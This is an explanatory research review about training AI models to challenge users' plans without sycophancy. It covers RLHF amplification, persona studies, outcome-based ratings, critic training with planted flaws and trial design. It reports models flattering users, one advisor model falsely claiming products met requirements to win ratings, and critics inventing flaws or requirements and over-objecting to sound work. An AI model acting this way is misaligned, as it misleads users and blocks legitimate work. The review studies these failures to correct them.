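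Two or three sentences are enough to acknowledge a user's decision to go ahead, and they should include the user's reason as well as the risk. A list of every risk the assistant mentioned would read like a disclaimer, written so that the assistant could later say it had warned the user. For a small purchase, "Understood, I'll order the cheaper one" is enough.

After that, the assistant should help as well as it would have if it had agreed from the start. The letter to the landlord should make the best honest case for her as a tenant, without hints of doubt or half-hearted phrasing. A weak letter would make her plan more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the forecast. The assistant still shouldn't mislead other people, though. If she also asks for a letter to the bank, it can present 3,600 customers as her forecast and give her reasons for it, but it should not describe them as customers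 she already has.

The assistant also should not try to cheer her up by telling her the shop is bound to succeed. A plan for the slow first months would help her more. It could include a budget that assumes 2,700 customers and a list of what she will cut first.

None of the experiments tested a closing record like this one. The case for it rests on the finding that people commit more readily when a procedure takes their input into account, and on ordinary reasoning about what the owner will need later. The record could backfire by reminding her of the risk just as she needs to get started, so a developer should compare it with a plain "Understood" before using it everywhere.

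Developers' published rules also combine candour with respect for the user's choice. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should give honest opinions and flag a course of action that seems mistaken, while respecting the final decision of the person it is working for. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, allowed polite pushback as long as the model respected the user's decision in much the same way. The October 2026 revision is founded on faithfulness to human intent and treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value.

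For the bakery owner, both documents support stating the objection and then writing the letter. They could lead to different behaviour if she had begun with "No feedback, please, just the letter." A model that gives most weight to her instruction might write only the letter, while one that models itself on a conscientious professional might add a sentence about the forecast, as an accountant probably would. With $14,400 at stake and the relevant figure in her own records, that sentence seems justified under either approach, because her instruction was about how she wanted to be helped and she still wants to run a profitable shop.

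Deferring to the user's choice also makes more sense when the user bears most of the risk. The bakery owner can accept a year of losses for herself, but not on behalf of a business partner who has never seen the sales records. In that case, the assistant should suggest that she show the partner the figures before signing.

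## Training an assistant to object when approval ratings favour agreement

Suppose raters compare two replies to the bakery owner. In one, the assistant just writes the letter to the landlord. In the other, it first points out that her existing shop had a slow first year. If criticism leaves raters less satisfied, as it often left members of human groups, the critical reply will tend to score lower.

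### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links choices between pairs to scores. If rA and rB are the scores of replies A and B, then

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If 60% of raters choose the agreeable reply, the formula implies that its score is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

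The developer could add a separate measure of quality, such as whether the reply found the problem in the sales records. Suppose the critical reply scores 0.5 higher on that measure. If the measure has weight w, the agreeable reply's total lead is 0.41 − 0.5w, so the critical reply scores higher overall only if w is above about 0.81. If 70% of raters had chosen the agreeable reply, w would have to be above about 1.69. A weight that works for mild objections may therefore be too small for the ones people most dislike.

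Reinforcement learning can then make a slight preference much stronger. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to one. The optimisation pressure, β, is how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. If the model starts out equally likely to write either reply and the agreeable one's reward is 0.41 higher, it writes that reply 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10. At the highest of these pressures, nearly every user could get the agreeable reply even though four in ten raters voted against it.

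The paper shows that at low pressure, sycophancy increases if agreeable replies score higher on average. At high pressure, a few agreeable replies with exceptionally high scores can increase it even when corrections score higher on average. A model that almost never endorses a false belief before this training has little sycophancy to amplify.

The paper also derives a penalty for agreement, the smallest change to the reward that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level. The penalty does not remove sycophancy that the model already had. It is also hard to apply to plans, because the paper defines sycophancy as agreement with a false belief. A developer can look up the answer to a trivia question but cannot yet check a forecast of how many customers the station shop will have.

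### Accuracy and approval in the same assistant

Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas that differed only in their instructions, and measured how much people liked each one. The accuracy results described earlier came from two of these personas. The objective persona judged claims on their merits, pointed out flawed assumptions without being asked, and kept its position unless the user gave a genuine reason to change it. The default persona had no added instructions. The soft-sycophantic persona affirmed the user before gently raising any concern, and the hard-sycophantic persona agreed with the user and backed down when challenged.

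| Measure | Objective | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on general knowledge, no pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy on a truthfulness test, under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Discussions after which an opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
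| Discussions after which confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Average gain in writing quality (0–5 scale) | 0.337 | 0.285 | 0.316 | 0.239 |

The first two rows come from different sets of questions, so only comparisons across a row are meaningful.

The last three rows come from two studies with human participants. In one, 200 people discussed content moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the personas. In the other, 198 people drafted two emails, one about an incorrect headphone order and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback.

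People in the discussion study rated the objective persona significantly lower for respect and satisfaction than each of the others. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the default. People also trusted it less than the default. A developer who used these ratings as a reward would train the model away from the persona that was most accurate under pressure.

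However, the studies do not show that candour helped anyone. Neither the rate of opinion change nor the quality of the final emails differed significantly between personas, though the emails may have been too easy to write for better feedback to matter much. Confidence fell more often after discussions with the objective persona than with the default, but the overall difference among the four personas was borderline after correction for multiple tests. It is unclear whether lower confidence is an improvement on policy questions that have no agreed answer.

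Participants may have disliked the objective persona's manner rather than its disagreement, because its instructions also told it to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so nobody rated the persona after it had helped them avoid a mistake.

Even good instructions left some bias in favour of the user's view. Naveed and Fain compared feedback on the same work with and without a statement that the user really liked it. Excluding ties, feedback was more positive with the statement in 94.7% of comparisons for the default persona and 65.2% for the objective persona. If the statement had no effect, the figure would be 50%. The bakery owner might get a kinder review of her forecast just by mentioning how excited she is.

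### What agreement does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that agreement can distort people's judgement, which gives developers more reason to resist ratings that favour it. They tested 11 models on 2,000 posts about disputes in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

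In a later experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% higher on how right they had been, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to make amends. This suggests that the harm comes mostly from what the assistant endorses, and that making it colder would not help. But the comparison was with a model that disapproved of the user's behaviour, so it does not show that agreeable advice is worse than no advice.

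*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in political conversations. In three experiments with 3,285 people, sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so a rater might mark down an accurate objection as unfair.

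Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that the third experiment compared chatbots that gave facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. People's attitudes changed mostly because of the one-sided choice of facts, while their enjoyment came from being validated. Developers may therefore be able to reward an assistant for choosing facts more fairly and keep much of the friendliness that people like.

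An assistant that opposes the user does not necessarily give a fair selection of facts. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule from sets of three numbers, starting with 2, 4 and 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but people often guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by two". A chatbot then supplied more examples.

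| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sets that fitted the rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| With instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% |

Examples chosen to contradict the guess worked better than the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, but only about half as well as random ones. A number puzzle is very different from a business plan, but the result is still a reason to reward an assistant for representing the evidence accurately rather than for disagreeing. If the owner's records show both a slow first year and a fast-growing third year, the assistant should tell her about both.

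Users do not seem to want unlimited agreement. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. In Naveed and Fain's study, participants did not rate either sycophantic persona significantly higher than the default. Ratings may thus favour a moderately agreeable assistant, similar to current ones, over a more flattering one. That would still hinder a developer who wanted to make the assistant franker.

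### Changing the instructions or the ratings

The easiest remedy is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. Naveed and Fain's objective prompt includes the rule that if a user repeats a claim more forcefully, "that is not new evidence". The prompt made the model more reliable under pressure, but it doesn't change the reward used in training. If the developer later trains the model on users' ratings, replies that follow the prompt less closely may score higher, and the model could gradually stop following it.

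Another remedy is to collect ratings later, when people know how their decision turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small language models that advised shoppers. A simulated customer asked about products, chose one and saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution they needed. Another language model, standing in for a human evaluator, then used that outcome to compare pieces of advice. For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other models on ratings given before the outcome.

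They then tested the models on 200 people, who rated the advice once after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. They scored the benefit as −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

| Result with human participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
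|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two assistants until they found out what they had bought. One model trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that televisions met a requirement when they did not. Collecting ratings after a simulated outcome removed the incentive to do this. The simulation could be inaccurate, but it did not depend on what the assistant had told the customer, so the assistant could not improve its score by making the customer too hopeful.

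A shop's first year is much harder to simulate than the resolution of a television. Users also can't easily judge advice that led them to abandon a plan. In the human study, shoppers who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. Similarly, if an assistant talks the bakery owner out of a shop that would have succeeded, she never sees the profit she missed and may thank the assistant for its caution. Training on such ratings could teach an assistant to discourage people. To avoid this, a developer would need to simulate the outcome of the original plan as well as the one the user chose.

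A developer can also ask experts to judge the reply, or give a rater or automated judge a rubric (a list of specific things to check). For the bakery, the rubric could include whether the reply mentioned the slow first year, whether its figures matched the records and whether it left the decision to the owner. The wording of the rubric matters, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that grading instructions can favour agreement by rewarding supportiveness.

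OpenAI used a rubric of this kind to train a model that reviewed computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had contractors give each critique an overall rating and score whether it caught a particular bug, left out any serious problem, or included invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug to check against.

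The contractors caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the models did, even though they had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. An accountant comparing two replies to the bakery owner could likewise miss the flaw that only one reply mentions.

### Training critics on planted flaws

McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, so that they would know of a real flaw when they rated critiques of the code. The contractors described the bug as if they had found it in a review, and they aimed for bugs that an existing AI critic would miss at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model on their judgements and used it to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, by reinforcement learning.

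On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both natural and planted errors. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters who had no known bug to look for disagreed too often about which critique was best, which made the reward less reliable.

The same method could work for plans. A developer could take a sound plan for a second bakery and raise the customer forecast from 2,700 to 3,600 while leaving the sales records unchanged. A reply that pointed out the mismatch would earn a reward even if raters found it less pleasant. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, however, planted bugs differ from the ones models produce naturally. Errors planted in business plans would also differ from real ones, because owners rarely go wrong by changing a single number in an otherwise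 careful budget.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that planted errors also failed as a training method. The models were trained on worked reasoning, of which 80% was correct and 20% contained one to four planted errors followed by corrections. They did not learn to correct themselves, even though the researchers based the errors on mistakes that similar models made. Correcting one's own reasoning differs from reviewing someone else's plan, and this training did not reward good critiques. Even so, a developer should include flaws from real plans rather than rely entirely on planted ones.

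OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as unsuitable for this because its design suited simpler tasks. The newer reviewer can read a whole project and run its code. That access helped a model catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved it further. The equivalent for the bakery would be an assistant that opens the sales records before it comments on the forecast.

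The reviewer's rule for when to comment is similar to the one given earlier for challenging a plan. Trębacz and colleagues let it miss some real problems so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

Trębacz and colleagues also advise against using one critic for both training and live use. Oversensitivity is tolerable in a critic that scores a model's work during training, and the developer can give that critic information that a user would leave out. A critic that talks to users has to work with incomplete information and keep their trust. For plans, this suggests using a strict private grader that is told where the planted flaw is, and a more selective assistant that talks to the plan's owner.

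### When a critic invents flaws

An assistant rewarded for finding flaws may learn to report flaws that don't exist. If every plan in the training data contains a flaw, the assistant can do well by always objecting, and it never learns what a sound plan looks like. It might tell the bakery owner that her rent will double after a year when nothing in the lease suggests it.

CriticGPT had a milder form of this problem. It invented bugs and complained about trivia less than ChatGPT did, but much more than human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Rewarding a model only for catching bugs would therefore encourage long lists of doubtful objections. Contractors working with CriticGPT invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, partly because they often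 deleted its comments.

The most direct remedy is to add sound plans to the training data and penalise serious objections to them. Suppose the assistant earns 1 point for correctly identifying a flaw, loses k points for a false alarm and scores 0 if it does not object. If p is the chance that the plan is flawed in the way it suspects, objecting pays when

p > k / (1 + k)

With k at 1, the assistant should object only when p is above 50%. With k at a quarter, it should object when p is above 20%, which might suit a decision about an expensive lease. If the data contain no sound plans, the penalty never applies, and objecting always earns more reward than not objecting.

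The sound plans should closely resemble the flawed ones. The flawed version of the bakery plan could forecast 3,600 customers against fixed costs of $12,000 a month, and the sound version 2,700 against $10,000. The sound version would make $800 a month even if the new shop started as slowly as the first. For that version, the assistant would be rewarded for writing that the forecast fits the records and that it found no serious problem. It could not reliably earn rewards by learning that second shops near stations are risky, because both versions describe such a shop.

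Some newer training methods for critics include sound cases. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes a small critic that learns to detect replies that misquote figures from a table. Its training data include error-free replies, and one version uses errors planted by simple rules. *ReCrit* (2026) rewards a model according to whether a solution is right before and after criticism:

| Before criticism | After criticism | Reward |
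|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |

Leaving a right solution alone scores 1.6 points more than making it wrong, and correcting a wrong one scores 1.1 points more than leaving it wrong. If a change always fixed wrong solutions and always spoiled right ones, it would raise the expected score only when the chance of an error was above 59%. That threshold is probably too high for a plan that could lose $14,400, so a developer would need different weights when a missed flaw is expensive.

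Experiments with critics confirm that the choice of reward matters. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that rewarding successful corrections helped a critic fix wrong answers but did little to stop it spoiling right ones. Two other rewards based on the revised answer helped the critic preserve right answers but did little to help it fix wrong ones. A developer therefore has to check both corrected and spoiled answers during training, because an improvement in one can hide a lack of progress in the other.

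A critic can also be rewarded for the wrong reason. It might correctly label the bakery plan as flawed but blame the ovens instead of the forecast. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) addresses this by having a model revise its answer several times using the same critique, then scoring the critique by how many revisions are correct. If a plan had a planted flaw, the critique would be scored by how many revisions removed it. A critique that blamed the ovens would score low because the revisions would leave the forecast at 3,600.

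Training only on criticism may also make an assistant worse at other work. *Critique-Coder* (2025) found that mixing critique training with ordinary training improved a model's coding more than ordinary training alone, but that critique training alone did worse. The bakery owner needs a good letter as well as objections, so the training data should include plenty of requests where the right response is to help without objecting.

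Finding plans that are sound may be the hardest part. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. If a developer labels a flawed plan as sound, training will penalize the assistant for pointing out the flaw. An expert should therefore check any objection to a supposedly sound plan before the developer counts it as a false alarm.

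## Testing whether the challenges help

An assistant can score well in training without improving people's plans. To find out whether its challenges help, a developer could test four versions of the assistant, all built on the same model, in a trial with small-business owners.

| Arm | What the assistant does with the owner's plan |
|---|---|
| No challenge | Does the task the owner asked for |
| Single recommendation | Does the task and recommends one course of action, with reasons |
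| Critique | Does the task and questions one important, doubtful assumption |
| Critique with a rival plan | Adds a second plan that rests on the opposite assumption |

Comparing the critique with no challenge shows whether the critique is worth including. Comparing it with the recommendation shows whether criticism adds anything to ordinary advice, so those two messages should be about the same length. The last arm shows whether a rival plan is useful enough to justify the extra reading.

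If the team has the resources, a fifth arm would give owners written instructions for questioning their own plans. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, such guidance increased reconsideration as much as an AI agent did.

### Running the trial

The team should randomly assign each owner to one arm for the whole trial. If it randomised individual conversations instead, what an owner learned from a critique in one session could affect a later session without one. Holding four sessions, two weeks apart, would also give owners time to get used to the critic, since practice made managers more favourable to structured dissent. Owners would bring their own plans, which they care about, to two of the sessions. In the other two, they would work on supplied plans whose flaws, if any, experts have already identified.

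| Measure | How the team would take it |
|---|---|
| Plan quality | At least three experts rate the plan before and after the session, without knowing the arm |
| Assumptions found | With the assistant switched off, owners list what must be true for a new plan to work, and the team compares this with the experts' list |
| Confidence | Owners give the chance that the plan will reach a named result, before and after the session |
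| Acceptance | Owners say how far they agree with the final plan |
| Follow-through | Three months later, the team checks which of the agreed steps the owner has taken |
| Return use | The team counts the owners who open the assistant again without payment or a reminder |

The team should check whether owners carried out the steps in their final decision, not those in the original plan, because an owner who decides against a lease and doesn't sign it has followed through. The team should also keep trying to collect data on owners who stop using the assistant. If the critique drives annoyed owners away, data from only those who remain will make the critique look popular.

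Confidence is easier to interpret when a supplied plan comes from a real business whose outcome the team knows. A common score is the squared difference between the stated chance of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better. Suppose 60% of the businesses survived. An owner who gave each one a 90% chance would average 0.33, compared with 0.24 for an owner who said 60% and 0.40 for one who said 20%. The score therefore improves when a critique corrects overconfidence and worsens when it merely discourages people.

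### Why quality and confidence need separate measures

*Beyond Black Boxes*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, shows how far the two can differ. It reports a December 2024 experiment with Aristotle, a strategy system built from several AI agents, and 976 managers from an online panel. Each manager planned a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They explained in at least 250 words how it would create value, estimated its chance of success and rated their confidence in the plan. Then they revised the plan with Aristotle, with GPT-4o or without AI. Two experts scored both versions without knowing which help the manager had received.

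The trial used a reduced version of Aristotle with three agents. One directed each request, another drafted plans, and the third explained and guided. Because this system structures people's reasoning as well as criticizing it, the trial is more useful for learning how to evaluate a strategy assistant than for judging whether dissent works.

The table shows how much more each measure rose with AI than without it. A negative figure means that it rose less.

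| Managers and measure | GPT-4o | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| All 976: expert-rated quality (1–5) | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| All 976: own estimate of success (percentage points) | +1.7 | +3.3 |
| All 976: own confidence (1–7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| 184 with ten or more years of managing: quality | +0.20 | +0.42 |
| 184 with ten or more years of managing: estimate | +0.8 | +4.0 |
| 184 with ten or more years of managing: confidence | +0.23 | +0.39 |
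| 113 with PhDs: quality | +0.55 | +0.16 |
| 113 with PhDs: estimate | +4.7 | +8.4 |
| 113 with PhDs: confidence | +0.12 | −0.06 |

On average, GPT-4o improved the plans by about a quarter of a point, while Aristotle did not improve them (p = 0.70). Yet Aristotle's users became more optimistic, so a team that measured only the managers' own estimates would have picked the wrong system. Across the whole trial, changes in those estimates correlated only weakly with changes in expert-rated quality (correlation of 0.17).

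*Beyond Black Boxes* concludes that experienced managers improved their plans with Aristotle "without confidence inflation", but its figures do not fit that description well. The managers' plans improved by 0.42 points (p = 0.046), and their confidence rose by 0.39 points (p = 0.012), more than it did in the full sample. The better plans may have justified the extra confidence, but nobody can check this because the start-ups were never launched.

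Managers with PhDs raised their estimates of success by 8.4 percentage points with Aristotle, but their plans did not improve significantly. Their confidence on the seven-point scale hardly changed. Whether they became more confident depends on the question used to measure it, so there is good reason to choose the question before the trial.

The subgroup results suggest hypotheses for another experiment. They include 32 estimates of an AI system's effect, one for each combination of two subgroups, two systems and eight outcomes. At the 5% level, one or two of these would probably look significant even if neither system had any effect. The quality gain for experienced managers was only just significant at that level, and it could easily be no larger than their gain with GPT-4o. A team that expects experience to matter should say so in advance and recruit enough experienced owners to test it.

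The trial also had only two human raters, whose scores agreed weakly with those of AI raters. Managers who had an AI system sent it an average of 2.1 messages, so the results mostly reflect brief initial use.

Using a task with a known result avoids some of the problems with raters. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people predicted which of two start-ups would be more successful. Using a language model changed how they thought about the problem but did not significantly change their accuracy. It also made them feel more overloaded with information and less like the analysis was their own, which would matter to a developer worried about commitment.

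### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the main outcome is whether the owner's final plan deals with a supplied flaw. Statisticians often express a difference between two success rates as

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

In the hiring experiment with AI facilitators, 56.5% of groups with a facilitator and 32.6% of groups without one chose the best candidate, which gives h = 0.49. The number needed in each arm is then

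n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / h² = 15.7 / 0.24, or about 66

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance that the trial will detect an effect of this size if it exists. Four arms would need 264 owners, each deciding alone.

If groups make the decisions, the unit of analysis is the group, because its members share one decision. The trial would need 66 groups per arm, or 198 people per arm in groups of three. With only 66 people per arm, in 22 groups, it would have about a 37% chance of detecting the effect. Several plans from one owner are not independent either. If their results correlate at 0.3, four plans from the same owner provide about as much information as two plans from different owners.

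Even 66 owners per arm is probably too few. The facilitator experiment had 46 groups per arm, which gives about 65% power for an effect of 0.49. Significant results from small experiments tend to overstate the true effect. The experiment also compared a mixture of AI help with no AI. The difference between a critique and a recommendation could well be half as large, and detecting it would take about 262 owners per arm. A team that can't recruit that many for four arms would do better to run only two.

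### When most plans are sound

The share of flawed plans in a test strongly affects how useful an assistant's objections appear. Suppose an assistant objects to 80% of flawed plans and 50% of sound ones, and that 10% of users' plans are flawed. Out of 1,000 plans, it objects to 80 of the 100 flawed ones and 450 of the 900 sound ones, so only 80 of its 530 objections, or about 15%, are warranted. If half of the plans in the developer's test were flawed, about 62% of the same assistant's objections would be warranted.

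Some real AI reviewers have false-alarm rates this high. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of hardware designs written in code, with one correct and one faulty design in each pair. The models reviewed one design at a time. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but those eleven rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The last two columns below show the same calculation for three of the models.

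| Model | Faulty designs rejected | Correct designs rejected | Warranted rejections if half are faulty | Warranted rejections if 10% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 77% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 63% | 16% |

These three models would score almost the same on a test that counted only the faults each one caught. Developers should therefore report the two rejection rates separately, then have experts review a random sample of users' plans to estimate how many are flawed.

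Models sometimes rejected correct designs because they invented requirements that were not in the specification. The weaker models did better when Mahmud simply had them trace the logic and give their reasons before the verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs.

Critics also sometimes identify the wrong flaw, which a test should count as a miss. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the actual fault in only 41%.

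### What recent benchmarks of plan critique have found

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can find flaws in research plans, which resemble business plans in that nobody has carried them out yet. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from published machine learning papers and made a second version of each with one planted flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. Anthropic's Opus 5 did best among the models that answered every item. It picked the sounder plan in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

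An assistant normally sees only one plan, though. When models scored each plan separately on a sample of 1,000 pairs, Opus 5 scored the sound version higher in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Models often noticed the relevant issue but excused it because the flawed plan was more detailed or followed common practice. An assistant might similarly excuse a bad forecast in a confident, well-formatted budget.

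Ebadian and colleagues left out pairs that were easy for their models, so these percentages do not show how often a model would miss a typical flaw. Human reviewers judged an estimated 86% of the pairs valid. In most of the disputed pairs, they thought the altered plan was a legitimate alternative or that the harm was unclear. Experts will probably disagree about business plans at least as often, so a test should leave out the cases they cannot settle.

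Noticing a problem seems to be much harder for models than knowing what to ask about it. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on descriptions of research methods that left out or confused something an implementer would need. On gaps that had caused trouble in real projects, the best model scored 9.6% at identifying the gap unaided, but 80.6% at proposing a useful question or check when told what the gap was. The 9.6% may slightly understate the model's ability, since each model could name only one problem and might have chosen a different real one.

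Requests from ordinary users produce a milder version of this pattern. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave 11 models 4,623 requests for recommendations that rested on a faulty premise, such as a request for a large-print book when the catalogue did not list print sizes. The models detected the problem in 51.5% of cases on average, and the best model did so in 60%. When they detected it, they usually explained it well. Developers improving a critic should therefore test detection separately from the quality of the written challenge, because well-written challenges can hide how often the critic misses a problem.

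### Planted flaws that are too easy to find

A team that plants flaws knows exactly what the assistant should find, but the test can make the assistant look better than it is. Mahmud tested 12 models on 42 hardware designs, using a planted fault and a real fault made by a language model for each design. The models missed the planted fault in 9 of 504 checks and the real one in 28 of 504. The real faults were probably harder to find because they were in code written to look right, whereas a planted fault often changes one visible symbol.

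*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a larger gap in a system that answers questions from a database. Checks by an AI judge held back 70–90% of the answers with planted errors, but the system held back only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The 70–90% figure also overstates how well the checks detect errors, because the system held back at least a third of the unaltered answers too.

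Sometimes the text around a planted flaw reveals it. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters examined 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into research papers and found that 34% did not fit well with the neighbouring sentences. If someone raises the bakery's forecast to 3,600 but leaves in a sentence about "a cautious 2,700", the assistant can find the flaw by noticing the mismatch, without questioning the forecast itself.

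A better test grades flaws by severity and includes real flaws as well as planted ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 subtle, clear or blatant errors in 30 research papers. A subtle error might slightly misquote a cited value, while a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion. Detection generally rose with severity, so an average detection rate would depend on how many blatant errors the team had planted. For the bakery, a subtle flaw could be a forecast of 3,000 customers and a blatant one a forecast of 36,000.

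Zubeldia and colleagues also gave reviewers unaltered copies of the papers. Their own system, Skepthical, raised 106 points about 15 astrophysics papers, and only 2.8% of the points were clearly false. That is a good rate per point, but each paper received about seven points on average, so a paper was more likely to receive a false point than the rate suggests. A team testing an AI that critiques plans needs to count false objections per plan as well as per objection, because users see all the objections to a plan together.

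### Judges who reward length

Owners in the critique arm will probably write longer plans, because they add answers to the objections. A judge who prefers longer plans would then overestimate how much the critique helped. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compared AI judges with human ones, the AI judges picked the longer reply 68.7% of the time when people had called a tie and the AI had not. People often preferred longer replies too. But *DEER* (2025) found little association between the length of 800 research reports and the scores an AI judge gave them.

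The team can check its judges with a method from *Judging the Judges* (2026). It would pad one copy of a plan with filler and remove something important from another. A good judge should prefer the original to the shortened copy, but not prefer the padded copy to the original. A judge who goes only by length will choose the longer plan in both comparisons.

AI judges also need to see each pair of plans in both orders. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 picked the right plan in about 66% of individual comparisons, but it did so in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

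### Satisfied users and simulated ones

Satisfaction should not be a trial's main outcome, because Naveed and Fain found that people can be least satisfied with the most accurate assistant. Researchers who chose between assistants by satisfaction could easily pick the one that doesn't challenge users.

Counting how often owners accept an objection is little better, since an owner who accepts everything will also accept the mistaken ones. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) gave students four sound and four flawed AI suggestions about their proposals and recorded which ones they adopted. The team running the bakery trial could use a similar design and subtract the share of mistaken objections an owner accepts from the share of correct objections they accept. An owner who accepted every objection or rejected every objection would score zero.

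Simulated users cost little and never miss a session, but they can give misleading results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed too little frustration, which made the AI agents look more successful than they were with people, and they also gave more positive feedback. A simulated bakery owner might politely count customers at the station when a real one would tell the assistant to just write the letter.

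Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulations matched real users least well for speakers of African American and Indian English. Because the direction of the error varies, a developer can't correct the results by subtracting a constant. Simulated users can help find confusing messages before the trial begins, but they don't actually sign leases or run shops, so they can't show whether an owner will follow through or come back.
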